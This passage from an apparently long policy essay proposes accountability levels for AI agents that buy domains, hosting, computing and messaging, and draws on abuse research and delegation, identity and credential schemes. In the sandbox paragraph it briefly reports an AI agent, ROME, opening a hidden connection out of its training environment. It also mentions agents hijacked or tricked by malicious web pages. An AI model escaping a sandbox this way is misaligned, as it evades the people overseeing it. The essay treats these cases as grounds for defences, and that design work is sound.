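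These amounts are invented, because neither study measured revenue per domain. But the explanation is consistent with what phishers did after Freenom closed. They had preferred free names, but they used about as many domains as before when the cheapest alternatives cost a dollar or two.

INFERMAL also leaves most of the difference between suppliers unexplained. The 14 features in the second model accounted for 11% of the variation in whether a domain was malicious. Adding a separate baseline for each registrar and top-level domain raised this to 47%. Those baselines may partly reflect price, but they may also reflect factors that the researchers did not record.

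### Why suspensions hurt pharmacies more than phishers

The evidence on takedowns is similarly mixed. eNom's suspensions cost pharmacy spammers real money, but INFERMAL found that phishers did not prefer registrars that were slower to suspend domains.

The difference makes sense because some kinds of domain need to stay up longer than others to make money. Levchenko and colleagues describe spammers who put a throwaway domain in the message and redirected visitors to a longer-lasting shop. About a third of the links the researchers visited redirected at least once. A spammer who loses a throwaway domain only has to buy another, but a shop's domain can keep bringing in customers for months, especially once it ranks well in search results.

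Phishers usually get much of their use from a domain within a day, so a few extra hours after blocklisting help them little. By contrast, a pharmacy with a domain registered at eNom stood to lose a name it might otherwise have used until the registration expired.

Even against pharmacies, suspending a domain usually works only if it happens early, because spammers expect to lose their domains within days and, as Liu and colleagues point out, budget for the loss.

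### What nobody measured

None of the studies randomly assigned a check to some customers and then tracked abuse. Random assignment would have separated the effect of the Chinese price rise from that of the paperwork, for example. A simple trial at one company would be easy to spoil, because a miner who was asked for a card could keep opening accounts until one didn't require it. Randomizing the order in which registrars adopt a check would avoid much of this problem and show whether abuse moved to registrars that had not yet adopted it.

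There is no good figure for how many honest people each check turned away. The most direct evidence comes from the illegal pharmacies. When one programme began asking new customers for photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, a spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were completed. This is one person's estimate, and people buying drugs illegally have unusual reasons to hide their names. It still suggests that a check can drive away most of a company's willing customers, a loss that a supplier would miss if it counted only the abuse it prevented.

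Almost all the studies counted domains, accounts or messages, which can be a poor measure of what victims lose. In Oest and colleagues' phishing data, a tenth of the attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. A check that stopped the half of attacks with the fewest victims would have protected at most 11% of all victims.

Criminals' revenue is no better as a measure, because it can be far smaller than the harm to victims. Clayton puts ransomware revenue at $16 million for 2015 to 2017, and estimates that victims' losses were several orders of magnitude higher. Even measured losses need to be compared with total activity. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value over seven years but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments.

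The same study estimates that payment fraud and similar crimes cost a typical citizen tens of dollars a year, and purely digital crimes tens of cents. Defending against the infrastructure behind both kinds of crime adds tens of dollars. Defence therefore already costs about as much as the crimes, so a new check could reduce abuse and still leave people worse off if it is expensive to run or turns away enough honest customers.

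## Which capabilities an agent should get at each accountability level

Checks take honest customers' time and money and reduce their privacy. A supplier should therefore require few checks when an agent requests something harmless, and more when it requests something that could hurt many people quickly. The five accountability levels below are a proposal for doing this. The reasoning draws on the evidence about domains, hosting and accounts, but the scheme does not come from any of the studies, and nobody has tested it.

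### The five levels

| Level | What the supplier has | Rough cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No known principal | Nothing |
| 1 | A contact that works, such as an email address or phone number | 8 to 26 cents for a Russian, British or American number |
| 2 | A traceable payment method and a spending cap | A stolen or virtual card, which may cover several accounts |
| 3 | A verified person or company that has signed a delegation to the agent | About $200 for a synthetic identity, less per account if reused |
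| 4 | Everything in level 3, plus a clean record and a deposit or contractual liability | The same, plus the wait and the money at stake |

Level 1 will deter hardly anyone, but it is useful because the supplier can tell somebody that their agent has malfunctioned or their site has been hacked.

At level 2, the agent should only be able to spend money that has already arrived, so GitLab's one-dollar card authorisation would not qualify. The spending cap must also be one the agent can't raise itself, unlike Stripe's default of $100 a month per provider, which a single command can change.

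At level 3, the supplier knows who the principal is and that the principal authorised this agent to place this kind of order. The supplier needs both facts because a verified customer can deny having sent the agent, and a signed delegation from a throwaway email account doesn't identify anyone. At level 4, the principal also has something to lose. Contractual liability is enough if a court can enforce it against the principal. Otherwise, the supplier should hold a deposit.

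Cloudflare's temporary accounts are at level 0 among the routes open to agents today, a free plan through Stripe Projects is at level 1, and a paid plan is close to level 2. Stripe's preview for other platforms would come near level 3 if the supplier required a legal name and somebody checked it. A platform that passes on only a verified email address stays at level 1.

The levels should apply to every customer, whether human or agent. *Back to the Future* (NIST, the US standards agency, 2026) warns that companies may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from the consumer, especially if the agent has the consumer's password. If only agents had to reach level 3, a criminal would have the agent pose as a person when filling in the web form. A supplier could still encourage agents to identify themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests separate channels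 for agents, with higher rate limits than the human ones.

### Checking that the principal sent the agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how a supplier could verify a delegation using extensions of the login standards that websites already share. For a domain order, it would work roughly like this:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, a company such as Google that vouches for who has signed in, and registers the agent there.
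2. The user signs a delegation token. This is a digital document that refers to both the user and the agent, and can set out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
3. The agent presents the token with its order.
4. The supplier checks that the user's and agent's records are genuine, and that the user has not withdrawn the permission.

The permission has to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce, such as "one name under .com or .dk, for at most $20, before Friday" rather than "buy a good domain for my bakery". South and colleagues propose that an AI model translate vague instructions into precise ones, and that the user approve the result. An agent later tricked by a malicious web page could then buy only one cheap domain. They acknowledge that the translation may contain errors the user misses, and that attackers may try to manipulate it.

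A delegation token is only as reliable as the identity it is linked to. South and colleagues allow that to be an email account, which would leave the supplier at level 1 however strong the cryptography was. A valid token also shows only that the principal wanted the purchase, and a phisher can sign one as easily as a legitimate customer can.

Payment protocols have the same limitation. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which turns the user's authorisation into a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. The mandate can show only whether the user approved the purchase.

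Delegation has a clearer benefit when something goes wrong. Under the law of agency, a principal can be liable for acts that a reasonable outsider would have thought the human agent had authority to perform. South and colleagues think it is uncertain how courts will apply this to AI agents, though a judge held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. With a signed delegation, the supplier would not have to argue that the agent appeared to have authority.

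### Identifying the agent as well as its principal

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system (one running copy, such as a particular chat session), much as aircraft have tail numbers. Chan thinks identifiers are most warranted for systems that make financial transactions or contact real people.

An identifier would mainly help suppliers apply quotas and stop individual agents. An agent can split a job among sub-agents, and Chan and colleagues point out that an identifier could link these to the agent that created them. Without such a link, a principal could start a hundred agents and claim a new customer's quota for each. Quotas should therefore count everything a principal obtains, however many agents place the orders. An identifier would also let the supplier stop one misbehaving agent without closing the principal's whole account.

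Identifiers can be stolen, and they are useful only if other companies recognise them. Attackers could also use leaked logs of agents' activity to work out which agents are worth hijacking.

A supplier could accept another company's certificate as proof of the clean record that level 4 requires, but such certificates can be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite research that found certified sites significantly less trustworthy than others, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from a seal. A supplier would do better to rely on its own records, or on a certifier that has to pay when it is wrong.

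### No finished standard for strangers' agents

A registrar that wanted to verify delegations in December 2026 would find many proposals but no settled standard for its situation. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plans for a project on agent identity. The project would concentrate on agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. External agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a registrar has to deal with, were left for possible later work.

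The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). That notice, for a talk on 10 November, still described the project as planned. NIST also began a series of posts on the subject. In the first, it described the FIDO industry group's work on tying agents' credentials to consumers' identities as in its early phases. The second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared in October.

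The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving every agent a unique, short-lived identity. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that US government agencies had no shared system for identifying AI agents. For now, level 3 would depend on private arrangements, such as a supplier's contract with a platform that verifies its users.

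### Proving that somebody is a person without giving a name

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition in which an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder appears to each service under a different pseudonym. Neither the issuer nor the services can link these pseudonyms, even if they cooperate. A service can then limit what each person gets, and keep out someone it has banned, without learning who they are.

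Personhood credentials would strengthen the weakest part of the scheme, because at levels 1 and 2 a banned customer can simply open another account. They would not qualify anyone for level 3, since the supplier would still have nobody to sue. Suppliers could reasonably give level 1 customers who hold a credential some of the level 2 allowances, which would help people who have no bank card.

The privacy protection also limits how much abuse a credential can prevent. A person banned by one registrar would have a new pseudonym at the next, with no link to the ban. If each of the more than a thousand accredited registrars allowed five domains per credential, one person could in principle register over 5,000. Adler and colleagues also favour several issuers, so that people can choose whom to trust, but a supplier that accepted credentials from five issuers might give one person five accounts.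 People could also rent out their credentials, as account mules already do with cloud accounts.

Adler and colleagues base the idea on the assumptions that AI cannot pass as a person offline and cannot break the cryptography. The second assumption holds only while issuers keep their cryptography up to date. Companies are starting to sell such systems. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World, which uses biometrics to establish that someone is human, launched tools for banks in October 2026 that include verification of AI agents.

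### Ranking what an agent can obtain

Three properties make a capability risky to hand out. It may harm people other than the buyer and supplier, an agent may be able to multiply it quickly, and the harm may occur before anyone can detect it. The table lists capabilities from least to most risky. The ratings are judgments, and the last column describes the evidence for each capability's level.

| Capability | Harm to others | Speed of multiplication | Harm before detection | Lowest level | Basis |
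|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated sandbox | Low | High | Rarely | 0 | Partly evidence |
| Page on a free subdomain | Moderate | High | Often | 1 | Judgment |
| One to five domains | Moderate | Low | Often | 2 | Partly evidence |
| Large computing | Low to very high | Moderate | Sometimes | 2 if prepaid, 3 on credit, 4 for training leading AI models | Evidence for the first two |
| Email or texts to strangers | High | Very high | Usually | 3 | Judgment |
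| Many domains | High | High | Often | 3, or 4 above 100 a month | Evidence of the problem, not the remedy |
| Opening or reselling accounts | High | Very high | Usually | 4 | Evidence of the problem, not the remedy |

An agent can run code in a sandbox without reaching anything outside it. Cryptocurrency miners have to connect to a mining pool to earn anything, so a sandbox with no outgoing connection and a short time limit is almost worthless to them. The sandbox also has to contain the agent itself, since the AI agent ROME opened a hidden connection out of its training environment.

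**Free subdomains.** Even a page that expires after 60 minutes can collect passwords, so at level 0 the host should show it only to the user, as a private preview. This is stricter than Cloudflare's current practice. At level 1 the page could be public, but the host would first scan it for login forms. The host would also choose the address, because the phishers who imitated PancakeSwap relied on choosing a misleading name.

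These restrictions would do more to stop phishing than the contact details, which cost a phisher a few cents. Requiring a card for every public page would be safer, but it would exclude many students and hobbyists, and a phisher could buy a domain for a dollar instead.

A payment that clears is a sensible minimum for registering **a few domains**, because free and nearly free names attracted abuse under both .cn and Freenom. Payment will not stop a phisher who expects to earn hundreds of dollars from one convincing name, so a registrar should require level 3 before activating a name that resembles that of a bank or other well-known brand, much as Belgium's registry already holds back suspicious registrations.

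**Computing.** The right level depends on who would bear the loss. Level 2 is enough for prepaid computing, because cryptocurrency miners would lose money on it. Providers should require level 3 before giving credit, because PurpleUrchin left its bills unpaid. For the thousands of chips needed to train a leading AI model, the provider should also find out who owns the customer and who will use the chips. No measured case resembles this one, so the requirement rests on a judgment about a very large possible harm.

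**Messages.** None of the measured cases concerns email or text services that agents can use, so this level also rests on judgment. A victim may read a message within minutes, and nobody can recall it. An agent sending ten messages a second would reach 36,000 people in an hour. Level 2 could include messages that recipients have asked for, such as order confirmations.

There is good evidence that criminals buy domains in bulk, but much less that stricter rules for large orders would help. The threshold of 100 domains a month is arbitrary, and each registrar should set its own based on how many its honest customers buy.

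**Accounts.** An agent that can open accounts for others can get more of everything else in the table, because each account comes with a new quota. A reseller should have to apply the same levels to its own customers, who could otherwise stay as hidden as MaxiDed's customers were. An agent that hands work to another agent should not be able to pass on more authority than it has. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that can enforce this.

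### What the levels would have cost the .bond buyer

The batch of 10,848 .bond names cost about $0.75 each. With a quota of five domains per account, the buyer would have needed 2,170 accounts, and each domain would have cost *p* + *a*/*q*, by the earlier formula.

No study has measured the black-market price of a registrar account. The nearest figure is the average price of verifying an account with an American phone number, which is 26 cents. At level 3 the buyer would need identities, which cost about $200 each, but could use each one at several registrars.

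| What the buyer needs for each account | Cost per account | Cost per domain | Cost of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rented phone number | $0.26 | $0.80 | $8,700 |
| An identity used at 100 registrars | $2 | $1.15 | $12,476 |
| An identity used at ten registrars | $20 | $4.75 | $51,536 |
| A separate identity | $200 | $40.75 | $442,136 |

If each domain earned $5, like the earlier invented spam domain, the buyer would make $4.20 per domain with rented phone numbers and 25 cents with identities used ten times. Using a separate identity for every account would cause a large loss. But a phishing domain that earned $500 would still make $459 after the same expense, so the accountability levels would deter bulk abuse far more than a few lucrative attacks.

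The table also shows a weakness in the scheme. An order for 10,848 domains should require level 4, but a buyer who splits it into 2,170 small orders needs only level 2. If phone numbers are the only obstacle, splitting the order costs an extra $564.

Registrars can narrow this gap by looking for related accounts. Thousands of new customers who bought meaningless .bond names on the same evening would have been easy to notice.

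### Grading by request, suspicion or record

Some suppliers, such as GitLab and Denmark's registry, already have graded checks, but these mostly depend on how suspicious the customer looks. Under this proposal they depend on what the customer wants, so customers can find out in advance what they will need to provide, and an abuser who looks innocent still can't get a thousand domains. However, a reputable web agency has to provide documents that it might have avoided with a good risk score. A supplier can combine the two approaches by using the accountability level to set the maximum a customer can get and a risk score to lower it.

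ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) presents a third option, proposed by the NetBeacon Institute. Registrars would restrict a new account according to its age and any reports of abuse, without needing to know who owned it. NetBeacon considers this more reliable and easier to implement than verifying customers. It would also protect anonymous publishers, and ICANN notes that it could avoid arguments over how many domains count as a bulk purchase.

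A good record is cheap to acquire, however, if the supplier misses most of the abuse. Suppose a registrar made customers wait a month and closed 68% of the fake accounts in that time, the share that Google disabled in Thomas and colleagues' study. Each surviving account would cost the attacker 81 cents instead of 26, and each .bond name would cost 91 cents instead of 80. Blocklists were also slow to list the .bond names, so an account that bought them in November could still have looked fairly clean in February. Level 4 therefore requires money at stake as well as a good record.

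### Newcomers and people without papers

A refugee without a passport or a writer who needs to stay anonymous could still use levels 0 to 2 if they had a way to pay. Those levels include a website on its own domain. The scheme would stop them from buying domains in volume or writing to strangers, which some of them have good reasons to do.

A refundable deposit could replace the identity check in many of these cases. Suppose a registrar held $10 for each domain for six months. A small web agency buying 20 domains would tie up $200 and lose $5 in interest at 5% a year. The .bond buyer would have had to deposit $108,480.

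The buyer's loss would depend on how many of the names the registrar acted against. If it acted against only 16%, as happened with blocklisted .pink domains, the buyer would lose an average of $1.60 per name. At 90%, the average loss would be $9. Six months is long enough to cover the delay before blocklists listed the .bond names. The registrar should not keep forfeited deposits, because it would then profit from accusing honest customers. The money could instead go to victims after the buyer has had a chance to appeal.

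A registrar could let customers who can't afford a deposit wait instead. A customer who had used five domains for three months without a complaint might get ten more. Patient criminals would get them too, so the allowance should grow slowly.

### Suppliers that ask for less

If only one supplier adopted the scheme, much of its abuse would probably move elsewhere, as abuse of .cn domains did. Visa's rules were harder to escape because they covered every bank in its network.

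The closest thing agents have to such a network is a catalogue that covers many suppliers, like the one in Stripe Projects. A platform with such a catalogue could apply the levels to all its suppliers and report which level each user had reached. But Cloudflare is inviting other platforms with signed-in users to connect in the same way, and the most lenient of them could attract abusive agents as .ru attracted spammers. Cloudflare could prevent this by capping each platform's users at the level the platform can prove they have reached.

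Some suppliers would adopt parts of the scheme out of self-interest. They lose money on unpaid bills and stolen free trials, so they already have a reason to check customers before giving credit. Registrars that profit from bulk sales have the opposite incentive, so ICANN would probably need to enforce the rule on registering many domains.

### Hijacked agents of verified users

An agent with level 4 access is a valuable target, because anyone who hijacks it gets all the access its principal spent months earning. The supplier therefore has to limit what the agent can do at any one time, even if the principal is entitled to more.

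Many agents carry permanent keys that work for anyone who copies them, a practice NIST criticises. If a web agency entitled to 1,000 domains a month gives its agent such a key, a hijacker can order all 1,000. A delegation that expires in an hour and covers only three domains and $40 limits the loss to $40.

Spending caps must also hold when several agents spend at once. If ten sub-agents all see $100 left in the budget, they could spend $1,000 before the total is updated. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving part of the limit before each transaction and then issuing a credential that works only once.

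Some harmful plans consist of steps that look innocent one at a time. Buying a domain is normal, and so is sending a newsletter, but an agent that buys a domain resembling a bank's and emails strangers a link to it within minutes is probably phishing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that records the session's history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. A supplier can do this only for the steps it sees, so an agent that buys the domain from one company and sends the email through another would get past this check.

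The same survey describes VERA, a system that could stop a hijacked agent by cancelling one link in a chain of delegations. A shared agent keeps its access as long as one of its users still has an independent, valid authorisation for it, so one compromised user doesn't stop everyone's work. However, every supplier has to check for cancellations before filling an order.

Asking the principal to approve every step is a poor substitute. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which users who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. It is better to require approval only for unusual events, such as the first order from a new supplier or a request for a higher level.

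### Who controls the identities?

If most agents had to reach level 3 through a few large identity providers, those companies would gain considerable power. South and colleagues point out that a provider in their system could follow a user's agents from one service to another and build a profile of what the user does. It could also cut somebody off from many suppliers at once, so a person who lost an account by mistake might be unable to buy computing or send a newsletter anywhere.

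One safeguard is to keep levels 0 to 2 independent of these providers, so that a ban never stops someone from running an ordinary website. South and colleagues also discuss verifiable credentials, signed digital statements that a user can show without going through a central provider each time. The user can reveal only what is needed, such as that a bank has verified them, without giving their name and address. For level 3, somebody would still have to hold the user's name. Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that discloses it only for a good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

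Accepting more identity providers would spread power among them but weaken the identity check. Criminals would look for the provider with the loosest verification, just as they rent phone numbers from the cheapest country that a service accepts. A supplier should therefore accept several providers but test them, and grant a lower accountability level to users of any provider whose customers cause much more abuse than those of other providers.
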